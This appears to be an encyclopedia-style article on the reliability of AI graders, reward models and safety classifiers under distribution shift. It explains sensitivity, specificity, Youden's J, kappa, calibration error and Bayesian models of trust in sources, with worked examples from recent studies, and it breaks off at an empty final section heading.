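# Reliability of AI graders and classifiers under distribution shift

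## Automated graders and how their errors are counted

An automated grader is a computer system that judges cases, such as whether an answer is correct, whether a request is harmful, or which of two replies is better. Most graders are now built on language models, and developers use them to score and train other AI systems and to screen what users send to those systems. Before relying on a grader, its makers usually compare its verdicts with human verdicts on a sample of cases. The grader is then used on other cases, and statisticians call a difference between the two populations distribution shift. A grader is reliable under distribution shift to the extent that the error rates from the check still describe its errors in use. Much of the vocabulary comes from medicine, which faced the same problem with diagnostic tests long before language models existed.

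### Four kinds of grader

A language-model judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to grade something, often against a rubric (a list of criteria). Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, used one to grade Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear above search results. They sent Google about 3,600 health questions. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then checked, one criterion at a time, whether each summary met the criteria physicians had written for that question, such as stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections.

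A reward model scores answers, and developers train another model to earn high scores from it. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a language model learns from these comparisons to give the preferred answer the higher score. This minimizes the need for direct human input (*Deep Learning for Physicists*, 2026). *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) uses a reward model in the last of its eight training stages, which is meant to improve open-ended answers that no mechanical test can check, and it uses no newly commissioned human labels. Developers also use reward models without training another model, by generating many answers and keeping the one with the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (2025) covers both uses. A score becomes a verdict when someone compares it with a cut-off or with another answer's score.

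Safety classifiers label text as harmful or harmless. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) monitors a deployed language model's traffic and refuses exchanges it classifies as harmful.

Its first stage is a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations (the numbers the model computes as it processes a text) instead of the text itself. The model computes those numbers anyway, so a probe adds very little computation. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The best probes did about as well as a judge built on Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has since put such probes into the public version of Gemini.

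People stopped checking every case by hand mainly because it took too long. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts compare pairs of finished documents, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Grading one model took nine comparisons on each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 in total, which is roughly a working year for one person. The team built a cheaper automated grader but still recommended the experts. Agnoli and colleagues had 41,180 criteria to grade and coders with no clinical training, and wrote that grading by hand "was not feasible". In *MKA*, Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind tested four models on a benchmark similar to GDPval, with 14,284 criteria. A language-model judge gave all of the roughly 57,000 verdicts behind the published scores. Checking live traffic is harder still, since having a second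 language model of similar ability read every request could double the cost of the service.

### The true label

Counting a grader's errors requires knowing the correct verdict for each case, called its true label. Someone has to choose the standard that determines this label. An answer key is enough for arithmetic, but the usual standard for medical advice is the judgement of physicians, who don't always agree.

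For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of OpenAI's health benchmark HealthBench, two physicians labelled the same 911 items and reached 0.756 on an agreement score whose maximum is 1. After their disagreements were adjudicated, the final labels agreed with one physician at 0.858 and with the other at 0.898. A grader that copied either physician perfectly would therefore still be marked wrong on some items. The GDPval experts agreed with one another on 71% of comparisons, and the automated grader agreed with them on 66%, only five percentage points below the experts' own rate. The three experts who checked each document for Singh and colleagues agreed 99.8% of the time, because their criteria named exact values and tolerances.

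An error rate measures how often a grader departs from a chosen standard, so where experts disagree, part of the rate reflects the choice of standard. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, assume that people either agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disputes, and treat the human verdict as the truth. The usual calculations of grader error make the same assumption.

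### Two kinds of error

A case is positive if it has the property that the grader or classifier looks for. For a grader that marks answers as correct or incorrect, a positive case is a correct answer. For a safety classifier, it is a harmful text, so "positive" does not mean good. The answer grader can err by marking a correct answer as incorrect or an incorrect answer as correct.

Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the grader calls positive, and specificity is the share of negative cases that it calls negative. Together they make up the grader's error profile. The base rate is the share of all cases that are positive. Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the values that Lee and colleagues use in their simulations, and marks 1,000 answers, 500 of which are correct. Correct answers are the positive cases here, so the base rate is one half.

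Of the 500 correct answers, the marker passes 0.9 × 500 = 450 and fails the other 50. Of the 500 wrong answers, it fails 0.7 × 500 = 350 and passes the other 150. A two-by-two table holds all of this:

| | Correct answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker passes | 450 | 150 | 600 |
| Marker fails | 50 | 350 | 400 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated down the columns of the table, but someone who has only the verdict needs the proportions along the rows. The marker passed 600 answers, of which 450 are correct, so a pass is right 75% of the time. It failed 400, of which 350 are wrong, so a fail is right 87.5% of the time. These percentages are the predictive values of the two verdicts. The pass rate is 60%, although only 50% of the answers are correct. Anyone who knows the two error rates can correct for that gap, but it can't be detected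 from the pass rate alone.

Unlike the lenient marker in the example, real judges can be too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a benchmark of questions about statutes, compares a language-model judge with human raters on answers from GPT-4o. Both marked 61.2% of the answers correct and 27.1% incorrect. The judge alone marked 0.9% correct, and the humans alone marked 10.8% correct. Measured against the human ratings, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of about 0.97. The humans agreed with almost 99% of its passes but only about 72% of its fails, often because the judge rejected an answer that was accurate but short on detail.

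### What the base rate does

Predictive values depend on the base rate as well as on the grader. Write $s$ for sensitivity, $c$ for specificity and $b$ for the base rate. The correct passes make up a share $s\,b$ of all cases and the wrong passes a share $(1-c)(1-b)$, so

$$\text{share of passes that are right} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + (1-c)(1-b)}.$$

The marker's figures give 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75, as before. When $b$ is small enough, the second term in the denominator is larger than the first, and even a good grader gives mostly false alarms.

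In *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, Silveira, Rocha and colleagues (2025) discuss an HIV test with a sensitivity of 99.7% and a specificity of 98.5%. In a general population where 0.24% of people carry the virus, a positive result is correct about 14% of the time. In a high-risk group where 23.1% carry it, a positive result from the same test, with the same error rates, is correct 95% of the time.

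Safety graders often work at low base rates too. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues at Meta, 2025) compared two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke a safety rule. The first judge had a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85. It flagged 63 of the violations and 133 harmless responses, so only 32% of its flags were right. The second judge had a lower sensitivity (0.57) and a higher specificity (0.92), and 41% of its flags were right.

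Which judge is better? Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, favours the second by 90% to 85%. But a judge that never flagged anything would beat them both with 92%, simply because 917 of the 1,000 responses were harmless. Collot and colleagues recommend reporting balanced accuracy instead, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Their case for it rests on Youden's J, a measure that dates from 1950 and always ranks graders in the same order:

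$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1.$$

A perfect grader has a J of 1. A grader whose verdicts carry no information, such as one that passes everything (sensitivity 1, specificity 0) or one that flips a coin, has a J of 0. A negative J means the verdicts would be more useful if reversed. The two safety judges score 0.61 and 0.49, the judge that never flags anything scores 0, and the answer-marker scores 0.6.

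If people compare two models with a grader that has the same error profile for both, the measured difference between the models is the true difference multiplied by J. For example, if one model really gets 10 percentage points more answers right than another, the marker with J = 0.6 will show a gap of 6 points.

J does not show the direction of the errors. A grader with the two rates swapped, 0.7 and 0.9, also has a J of 0.6, yet at a base rate of one half its passes would be right 87.5% of the time instead of 75%. Which error matters more depends on what happens after the verdict. If a person has to review every flag, the second of Meta's judges may well be the better choice, regardless of J. Silveira and colleagues treat that choice in medicine as a clinical decision rather than a statistical one, and for graders it is not a statistical decision either.

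### From the check set to later cases

Once a grader is in use, the true labels in the table's columns are no longer available. The owner of the answer-marker sees 600 passes and 400 fails but cannot tell which passes belong to wrong answers. Similarly, the unsafe items that a safety classifier misses are mixed in with the ordinary traffic it passes, as *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) points out. Sensitivity and specificity therefore have to be measured on a labelled check set, in which each case has both a true label and the grader's verdict. (Lee and colleagues call it a calibration dataset, Collot and colleagues a golden set.) HealthBench comes with a large check set, which *MeditronFO* (2026) used to test a grader of its own. *MeditronFO* gives its size as 29,511 judgements on 3,671 conversations, with each judgement labelled by two to five physicians.

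Singh and colleagues describe a smaller check set for MKA. Experts graded one document for each of 50 of the benchmark's 200 tasks. The judge failed 2.1% of the criteria that most experts had passed and passed 7.1% of those that most experts had failed, which gives a sensitivity of about 0.98 and a specificity of about 0.93. The 7.1% has a 95% confidence interval of 3.6% to 11.4%, which more labels of the same sort would narrow.

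More labels of the same sort would not fix a second problem. To save the experts' time, the team gave them only criteria with an importance weight of 3 or more out of 5. In the full benchmark, 48% of the criteria have a weight of 1 or 2, so the judge was not tested on the kind of criteria that make up nearly half its work. Singh and colleagues warn that the agreement may not carry over exactly to low-weight formatting checks. They also dropped some redundant passing criteria to balance the set, so its base rate is partly their own choice. *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests* notes that medical researchers similarly decide how many sick and healthy people to enrol. Predictive values calculated from such data hold only for the chosen mix of cases.

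A gap between the check set and later cases is hard to avoid. Human labels are expensive, so people collect them in advance and reuse them as new cases arrive. Agnoli and colleagues confirmed that, on 3,000 labelled examples from HealthBench (2025), GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. They then used it to grade search summaries that Google produced in September 2026. Those summaries come from a different population because another system wrote them in another format, and the share that meets a given criterion may also differ.

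If the base rate changes but sensitivity and specificity do not, the formula above gives the new predictive values. Lee and colleagues assume that sensitivity and specificity stay the same because the same judge with the same prompt marks both sets, though they concede that the length or style of the answers could change them. Kramár and colleagues found that the assumption failed for probes trained on short prompts, which did badly on long ones. The answer-marker's sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.7 were measured on one collection of answers, and may not hold when the next thousand come from a new model or from harder questions.

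## Consistency, accuracy and calibration as meanings of reliability

When people call a grader reliable, they may mean that it gives the same verdict every time, that its verdicts are mostly true, or that it produces few false positives and false negatives. Bonzio, Landes and Osimani (2020), in *Reliability*, describe a study of medical scans that makes much the same distinctions between repeatability, a tendency to lead to true beliefs, and sensitivity and specificity. Some graders also report a confidence level, and "reliable" may then mean that this confidence matches how often they are right. A grader can do well on any one of these measures and badly on the rest.

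### Consistency

In psychological testing, a reliable test gives the same person about the same result twice. The equivalent for a grader is test-retest reliability, which is how well its verdicts agree when it grades the same cases twice. This is easy to measure because it doesn't require true labels.

A grader that passes every answer is perfectly consistent, but its Youden's J is 0. If only 10% of the answers are correct, it is wrong 90% of the time, and any confidence above 10% in its verdicts is too high.

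Stricter tests of consistency change something that shouldn't matter, such as the layout of an answer. A grader that passes every answer would also pass these tests, so they should be paired with tests in which the verdict ought to change. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes software from the research organisation RAND that runs both kinds. The software reformats, paraphrases, lengthens or shortens answers, and rewrites others so that the correct verdict flips. The paper reports results for four judges on each of four benchmarks. On FORTRESS, a benchmark about misuse that threatens national security, the judges averaged 83% on unaltered duplicates and 50% on the flipped answers.

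Dev and colleagues conclude that format changes do more damage than paraphrase, but their results on student essays, which the judges scored from 1 to 6, only weakly support this. The three formatting tests gave averages of 35%, 52.5% and 40%, while plain duplicates of the essays gave 37.5%, so the formatting may have had little effect. With only ten essays in a test, one essay also moves a judge's percentage on that test by ten points.

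### Agreement beyond chance

Percentage agreement includes agreement that would have come about by luck. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, takes it out:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the two sets of verdicts were unrelated but each kept its own proportions of passes and fails. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than luck.

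In the earlier example, the answer-marker graded 1,000 answers, half of them correct. It passed 600 and agreed with the true labels on 800. If it had chosen which 600 to pass at random, about 300 of those would have been correct, and about 200 of the 400 it failed would have been wrong. The agreement expected by chance is therefore 500 out of 1,000, and kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

Now suppose that 900 of the 1,000 answers are correct. With the same error profile, the marker passes 810 correct answers and fails 70 wrong ones, so its agreement rises to 88%. But the agreement expected by chance is now 77.2%, and kappa falls to 0.47. A grader that passed everything would have a higher agreement, 90%, but a kappa of 0. Raw agreement can therefore make a grader look better than it is when one label is much more common than the other. Kappa corrects for this, but it also depends on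 the mix of labels, so the same marker has a different kappa in the two examples.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) measured both quantities for 21 language-model judges from nine providers, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, using about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons of two answers, labelled with human experts' preferences. JudgeBench has 350 items labelled for objective correctness, and RewardBench has 2,981 pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. On MT-Bench, the judges matched the human preference in 79% to 85% of comparisons, but their kappas were 34 to 41 points lower, at 0.38 to 0.51.

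Chance explains only part of that gap, although Norman and colleagues attribute all of it to chance. MT-Bench has three labels (first answer better, second better, tie), and they put chance agreement at about one in three. An agreement of 85% would then give a kappa of 0.78, but they report about 0.48. This is probably because the percentages exclude every comparison that people called a tie, while the kappas seem to include them. RewardBench has no ties, so its gap of 6 to 21 points, about 10 on average, is probably a fairer measure of the effect of correcting for chance.

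The judges' ranking also changed with the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, a fall of 15 places according to the paper's table of ranks and 14 according to its abstract. Eleven of the 21 judges moved by at least four places. Some of this movement means little, because the MT-Bench kappas of judges next to each other in the ranking differ by less than a point on average. The JudgeBench kappas are much further apart, from 0.27 to 0.88, so Llama's fall there is hard to dismiss. Its raw agreement with the labels was 84% on MT-Bench and 66% on JudgeBench.

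### Repeatable mistakes

Psychologists call a test valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A test can give repeatable results without being valid, as some of the judges in Norman and colleagues' study did. Seventeen of the judges graded the same comparisons three to five times, at the setting that makes a model's output least random. Norman and colleagues also showed each pair of answers in both orders to check whether judges favoured an answer because of its position.

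The most repeatable judge on MT-Bench was Qwen 3 8B, which scored 0.992 out of 1. It also had the strongest position bias of all 21 judges. The share of wins it gave to one position was 19 percentage points away from an even split. On JudgeBench it was almost as repeatable (0.979), yet it changed its verdict on 37% of the pairs when the two answers swapped places. The second most repeatable judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had the second strongest bias, at 12.5 points. The third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had a bias of only 4 points, so high repeatability doesn't imply bias. But high repeatability can't rule out bias either, because a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable.

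Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, reached a similar result with a method from exam design. Item response theory separates a pupil's ability from the properties of the exam questions. Choi and colleagues put the hidden quality of the thing being graded, $\theta$, in the place of ability, and different versions of the judge's prompt in the place of questions. The probability of a score of at least $k$ is then

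$$P(\text{score} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha(\theta - \beta_k)}}.$$

Here $\beta_k$ is the quality at which an item has a 50% chance of scoring $k$ or more, and $\alpha$ describes how sharply the judge separates items just above that point from items just below it. Each prompt version has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta_k$, while each item's $\theta$ is the same across versions.

One study gave seven models an original prompt and three trivially altered versions, with typos, extra line breaks or synonyms. It measured marginal reliability, the share of the variation in estimated quality that reflects differences between items rather than uncertainty in the estimates. Values above 0.7 counted as acceptable. It also measured how much a model's use of the scale shifted between prompt versions, with values up to 0.10 counted as acceptable. No model met both standards on every criterion. When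 GPT-4o graded how natural a dialogue sounded, this shift fell from 0.28 to 0.10 with a more detailed prompt, and to 0.01 when the model also reasoned step by step.

The judges of computer-generated images had marginal reliabilities of 0.80 to 0.96, the highest of any task. Yet their scores had almost no correlation with human scores of the same images, which the marginal reliabilities alone would not have shown. Choi and colleagues suggest that these judges may be responding to different aspects of an image than people care about.

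### Truth frequency and the error profile

Philosophers use reliability to mean a process's tendency to produce true beliefs. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, argued that whether a belief is justified depends on whether the process that caused it is reliable in this sense, a position known as process reliabilism. Wishful thinking often leads to error, so it doesn't justify beliefs. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards has a better justified belief than someone who glimpses it far off, because people make fewer mistakes at 30 yards. Goldman did not say how often a process must produce true beliefs, except that it need not always do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) puts the required frequency well above one half.

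If someone believes whatever a grader outputs, the fraction of those beliefs that are true is the grader's accuracy. Bayesian models of information sources treat this accuracy as an unknown to be learned. Goldman noticed that a process's "tendency" to be right could mean how often it is right in actual use or how often it would be right in other realistic circumstances. He left the choice open because people ordinarily assume the two frequencies are about the same, but that assumption is in doubt under distribution shift.

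A worthless grader can still be right most of the time, like the judge that never flags anything. A grader that flagged a random 1% of the responses in the Meta comparison would be right about 91% of the time, but its J would be 0. Two runs would agree on 98% of the responses, but this is the agreement expected by chance, so the kappa between them would be 0. If the grader always stated 50% confidence, it would also be miscalibrated, because it would be right about 91% of the time.

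The error profile identifies such a grader, and it can also distinguish graders that have the same accuracy. Dev and colleagues edited records of AI agents at work to produce 16 that broke a rule and 16 that complied. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each judged 26 of the 32 correctly. Opus caught 11 of the 16 violations and cleared 15 of the 16 compliant records, while Gemini caught 14 and cleared 12. If only 1% of records contained a violation and these rates held, Opus would be right about 94% of the time and Gemini about 75%. But 16 cases are too few to estimate these rates precisely, since catching 11 of 16 violations is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 44% to 86%.

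A decent error profile also doesn't guarantee the other properties. A grader could flag every violation and a random 40% of compliant records, and always report 100% confidence. Its J would be 0.6, the same as the marker's. If 1% of records contained a violation, only 60% of its verdicts would be right, and two runs would agree on 52% of records, barely more than expected by chance. Its confidence would exceed its accuracy by 40 percentage points.

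### Calibrated confidence

A grader's confidence is calibrated if, for every level of confidence it states, that proportion of the verdicts is right. Among verdicts given with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. The usual summary of how far a grader departs from this is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, sort the verdicts into $M$ bins by stated confidence, find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of verdicts that are right, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

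$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{share right}_m - \text{average confidence}_m\,\bigr|,$$

where $n_m$ is the number of verdicts in bin $m$ and $N$ is the total. Suppose a grader gives 600 verdicts with 90% confidence, of which 480 (80%) are right, and 400 verdicts with 60% confidence, of which 240 (60%) are right. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

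A grader can have a low calibration error and still give uninformative verdicts. If half the answers in a set are correct, a grader that flips a coin and reports 50% confidence is perfectly calibrated in the long run. But it is right only half the time, has a Youden's J of 0, and agrees with itself on repeated runs no more often than chance.

Calibration errors in opposite directions can also cancel. Suppose a grader states 80% confidence in every grade and is right on 90% of short answers and 70% of long ones. On an equal mix, its expected calibration error is 0. On long answers only, the error rises to 0.10, although the grader itself has not changed. A safety classifier's calibration error may rise in the same way when a new kind of attack appears.

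Norman and colleagues did not measure calibration for any of their 21 judges. They would have needed the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words, which most of the providers don't release.

### The generality problem

An accuracy rate such as 80% describes a class of verdicts rather than a single verdict, and every verdict belongs to many classes. Goldman saw that this is a problem for his theory, and Conee and Feldman (1998) developed it into a sustained objection in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*. In their example, Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe there is a maple tree nearby. His process counts as forming beliefs by sight, which is fairly reliable. It also counts as recognising maples by their leaves, which is more reliable, and as identifying trees behind a solid obstruction (the window pane), which is usually unreliable. A reliabilist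 has to say which of these truth frequencies decides whether Smith's belief is justified.

Conee and Feldman ask for a general rule for picking the class, so that people can't just pick the one that gives the answer they already wanted. The rule must also give plausible results and must not covertly rely on the quality of the believer's evidence. They argue that no proposed rule meets all three conditions.

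One proposal is to use the classes that ordinary people use. Erik Olsson points to psychological research in which people overwhelmingly call an animal a "dog" rather than an "animal" or a "labrador", and he suggests that people also settle on a middle level when they classify ways of forming beliefs. Martin Jönsson tested this by showing people clips of characters reaching conclusions, and the viewers tended to choose the same verbs. Conee and Feldman had already objected that everyday classes are too broad. For example, a hasty glance is enough to establish that there is a tree in the yard, but not how many leaves it has.

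Other philosophers look to psychology for narrower classes. Jack Lyons would group together beliefs that the same mental algorithm produces when the factors that affect it, such as the light, are the same. James Beebe would divide a class until further division makes no statistical difference to how often its beliefs are true. Critics reply that this could end with one class of only true beliefs and another of only false ones. Goldman had noted in 1979 that, in the extreme case, a class with a single member is either completely reliable or completely unreliable.

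A third reply is that everyone has this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Goldman later gave the example of Geraldine, who sinks more than 80% of her basketball shots at the local gym. Her friend can see that her method is fairly reliable without being able to say exactly what it is. That seems right, and it applies well to graders, since their owners rarely know how a verdict came about. But the 80% figure covers only shots at that gym, and it is little guide to how she would do outdoors in the wind.

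For example, Llama 3.3 70B, used as a grader, agreed with the labels on 84% of MT-Bench comparisons (leaving out ties), 66% of JudgeBench items and 89% of RewardBench pairs. Pooling the last two benchmarks gives 87%, because RewardBench has more than eight times as many items as JudgeBench, while weighting them equally gives 78%. Neither figure is the grader's real accuracy, because accuracy is defined only for a specified class of cases and, if the class is mixed, specified proportions. The same is true of kappa and calibration error. It is also true of sensitivity and specificity, unless those rates stay the same from one kind of case to another.

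Statisticians call this difficulty the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, distinguish its traditional form, which concerns the probability for one individual, from the form that arises when a system predicts many such probabilities at once. A grader's owner can often avoid the traditional form, because deciding whether to use the grader on next month's cases requires only an error rate for those cases as a group. The owner still has to choose which labelled cases should represent them. A narrow class resembles the new cases more closely but contains fewer labels, and a class as small as the 16 violations in Dev and colleagues' test provides little evidence.

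The class must also specify a period. The philosopher Matthew Frise points out that a process can be more reliable at one time than at another, and that reliabilists have not settled which period counts. Weather forecasting, for example, is more reliable now than it was twenty years ago. Norman and colleagues ran their whole study within five weeks in March and April 2026. They warn that providers sometimes change the models behind a service without announcing it, so their figures describe the judges as they were in those weeks.

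## Learning how reliable a source is from its reports

Measuring a grader's accuracy requires labelled cases, and sometimes the user has none. The user then has only the grader's verdicts and some prior opinion about the cases. Philosophers call this the problem of testimony, in which someone hears a claim from a stranger and must decide how much to believe the claim and how much to trust the stranger.

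*How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) compares two ways of estimating how reliable a source is. Outcome-based updating checks the source's reports against what turned out to be true, as the makers of a pregnancy test do before they sell it. A labelled check set allows the same check for a grader. Expectation-based updating checks the reports against what the listener already believes. If a stranger says that the Earth is flat, the listener becomes very slightly more inclined to believe it and much less inclined to trust the stranger.

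### A source that is either truthful or random

The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann gave this idea a simple mathematical form in their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). The listener starts with a probability $h$ that the claim is true and a separate probability $r$ that the source is reliable. A reliable source always reports the truth, while an unreliable one says "yes" with probability $a$ whether or not the claim is true.

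A "yes" can therefore come about in two ways. Either the source is reliable and the claim is true, which has probability $hr$, or the source is unreliable and happened to say "yes", which has probability $a(1-r)$. Bayes' rule divides the probability of the first way by the total:

$$\text{trust after a "yes"} = \frac{hr}{hr + a(1-r)}.$$

To get the new belief in the claim, add the cases in which an unreliable source said "yes" and the claim was true anyway:

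$$\text{belief after a "yes"} = \frac{hr + h\,a(1-r)}{hr + a(1-r)}.$$

Suppose that $r$ and $a$ are both 0.5 and that the listener thinks the claim unlikely, with $h = 0.2$. Trust falls from 0.50 to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.25) = 0.29, while belief in the claim rises from 0.20 to 0.43. Other starting beliefs give different results:

| Belief before | Trust before | Trust after a "yes" | Belief after a "yes" |
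|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.92 |

The listener's belief in the claim rises even though they now trust the source less. A random answer is no evidence either way, so the remaining chance that the source is truthful makes the claim more likely.

A "yes" raises trust in a source only if $h$ is greater than $a$, because a reliable source says "yes" with probability $h$ and a random one with probability $a$. The effect of a pass on trust in a grader therefore depends on the grader's suspected leniency. If the user thinks an unreliable grader would pass 90% of answers, a pass for an answer that was 80% likely to be correct lowers trust slightly, from 0.50 to 0.47.

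In this model, the listener's trust in the source, $r$, is also their estimate of Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. From the listener's point of view, the source has a sensitivity of $r + a(1-r)$ and a specificity of $r + (1-a)(1-r)$, which add up to $1 + r$. The answer-marker with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 corresponds to $r = 0.6$ and $a = 0.75$. Describing a source by $r$ and $a$ is equivalent to describing it by sensitivity and specificity for a single verdict, but not over many verdicts, because in Bovens and Hartmann's model one proven mistake shows that the source has been answering at random all along.

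In *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, the economists Noor and Yang (2026) derive a more general rule from assumptions about rational choice. Their listener is told a source's error profile but thinks a different profile might be the true one. A report raises the listener's trust in the stated profile only if it was more probable under that profile than under the alternative. Bovens and Hartmann's rule is the special case in which the stated profile is error-free and the alternative is answering at random.

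A rare report can therefore damage trust even if it would be equally rare whether or not the claim is true. In Noor and Yang's example, a text message asks for money, apparently from a sibling who hardly ever texts. Such a message is improbable whether or not the sibling needs help, so the recipient starts to suspect a scam. Under ordinary Bayesian updating with complete trust, only the ratio between the message's probabilities in the two cases would matter.

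### A source that can be systematically wrong

Erik Olsson's model (2011) allows for degrees of reliability. Each source has a fixed chance $x$ of reporting truly, and the listener has a probability distribution over $x$ from 0 to 1. At 1 the source is always right, at 0.5 it is no better than a coin flip, and at 0 it is always wrong. A source that is always wrong is called anti-reliable, and would be as useful as a perfect one to a listener who knew to reverse its reports. The chance $x$ is the same for true and false claims, so sensitivity and specificity are equal, and the model does not fit a lenient marker.

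Write $\tau(x)$ for the listener's distribution over $x$ and $m$ for its mean. After a "yes", the two updates are

$$h' = \frac{m h}{m h + (1-m)(1-h)}, \qquad \tau'(x) = \frac{x h + (1-x)(1-h)}{m h + (1-m)(1-h)}\;\tau(x).$$

The first is Bayes' rule with $m$ as the source's accuracy. The second gives more weight to high values of $x$ if the listener thought the claim likely, and to low values otherwise.

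Simulations of this model usually start from the distribution $\tau(x) = 2x$, which has a mean of about 0.67. This describes a listener who thinks the source is probably more reliable than a coin flip but is far from sure. If the listener's prior belief in the claim, $h$, is 0.2, a "yes" lowers mean trust to 0.58 and raises belief in the claim to 0.33. If $h$ is 0.8, a "yes" raises trust to 0.72 and belief to 0.89. Once mean trust falls below 0.5, a "yes" makes the listener believe the claim less.

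The model can represent a source that always lies, but a listener who begins with some trust will not usually detect it. Suppose the listener has no opinion about a false claim ($h = 0.5$) and the source asserts it twice. The first assertion raises belief to 0.67 and leaves trust unchanged. The listener now leans towards the claim, so the second assertion seems correct and raises belief to 0.80 and trust to 0.70. Starting with a mean trust of exactly 0.5 would not help, because the listener would learn nothing about the claim from any report.

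### When the listener's expectations are wrong

In both models, a source gains credibility by agreeing with the listener. That is sensible if the listener is usually right, but people often want a grader for the cases they can't judge well themselves.

Suppose a user thinks each of five unrelated answers has a 20% chance of being correct, when in fact all five are correct. One grader passes them all, and another shares the user's mistake and fails them all. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, with $r$ and $a$ at 0.5, each surprising pass multiplies the odds that the grader is reliable by 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4, and each expected fail multiplies them by 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. After five verdicts, the user's trust is 1% in the grader that was always right and 91% in the one that was always wrong.

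How bad this is in practice depends on the user's calibration. Suppose the user gives each answer in a set a 20% chance of being correct. If 20% of them are correct, one verdict from a perfect grader raises the user's trust in it from 0.50 to 0.55 on average, while one from a grader that flips a coin lowers trust to 0.45. The verdicts therefore separate the two graders, though slowly. But if 80% of the answers are correct, average trust falls to 0.35 for the perfect grader and still falls to 0.45 for the coin-flipper, so the user ends up trusting the coin-flipper more.

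A milder form of the problem remains even if the user's expectations are calibrated. Noor and Yang prove that, in the ordinary case where partial trust doesn't reverse the direction of an update, confident people become more confident on average if the source's sensitivity and specificity are both higher than their alternative theory of it assumes. For example, suppose a user gives equal weight to the marker's true error profile (0.9 and 0.7) and to the possibility that it is flipping a coin. The user is 90% sure that an answer is correct, and 90% of such answers are correct. After the marker's verdict, the user will be 92% sure on average, whereas a user who fully trusted the true profile would average 90%. The difference arises because the first user discounts unwelcome verdicts too heavily.

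### Simulations with a known truth

Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, tested both models in a simulated world. In each run, a single source made ten reports about a claim that was either true or false. They varied the source's chance of reporting correctly and the base rate of true claims, each from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, and ran each of the 441 combinations 1,000 times. They scored the final beliefs by their squared distance from the truth.

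One simulated listener used Olsson's model and another used Bovens and Hartmann's, applied to one report at a time. A third assumed throughout that the source was right about two-thirds of the time. When all three began with no opinion about the claim, they were about equally accurate, so learning about the source brought almost no benefit over a fixed guess. None of them coped with sources that were usually wrong.

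The result changed somewhat when Merdes and colleagues gave the listeners the base rate. If nearly all claims were true, or nearly all false, the Olsson listener's trust came close to the source's real reliability. The Olsson listener also formed noticeably more accurate beliefs than the other two when the source was usually wrong, though large errors remained. But with very good sources and extreme base rates, it did worse than the listener with fixed trust, because its expectations were so strong that it practically ignored the source's reports.

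In these simulations, all ten reports concerned the same claim, whereas a grader normally gives one verdict on each of many cases. A user with calibrated expectations about many different cases has more evidence of the grader's reliability, as the slow separation of the perfect grader from the coin-flipper suggests. The finding that learning brings almost no benefit may therefore not apply to graders, but the tendency to trust a source less when it reports a surprising truth does.

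Revising trust can also polarise people. In *Knowledge through social networks* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2024), simulated listeners began with the same beliefs and received random evidence of the same quality. A group counted as polarised if at least one member ended up more than 99.9% sure that the claim was true and another more than 99.9% sure that it was false. When listeners did not communicate, groups never polarised if trust was fixed, but some did if listeners judged a source by how well its reports fit what they already believed. Communication made polarisation more common.

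### Two problems that the models leave open

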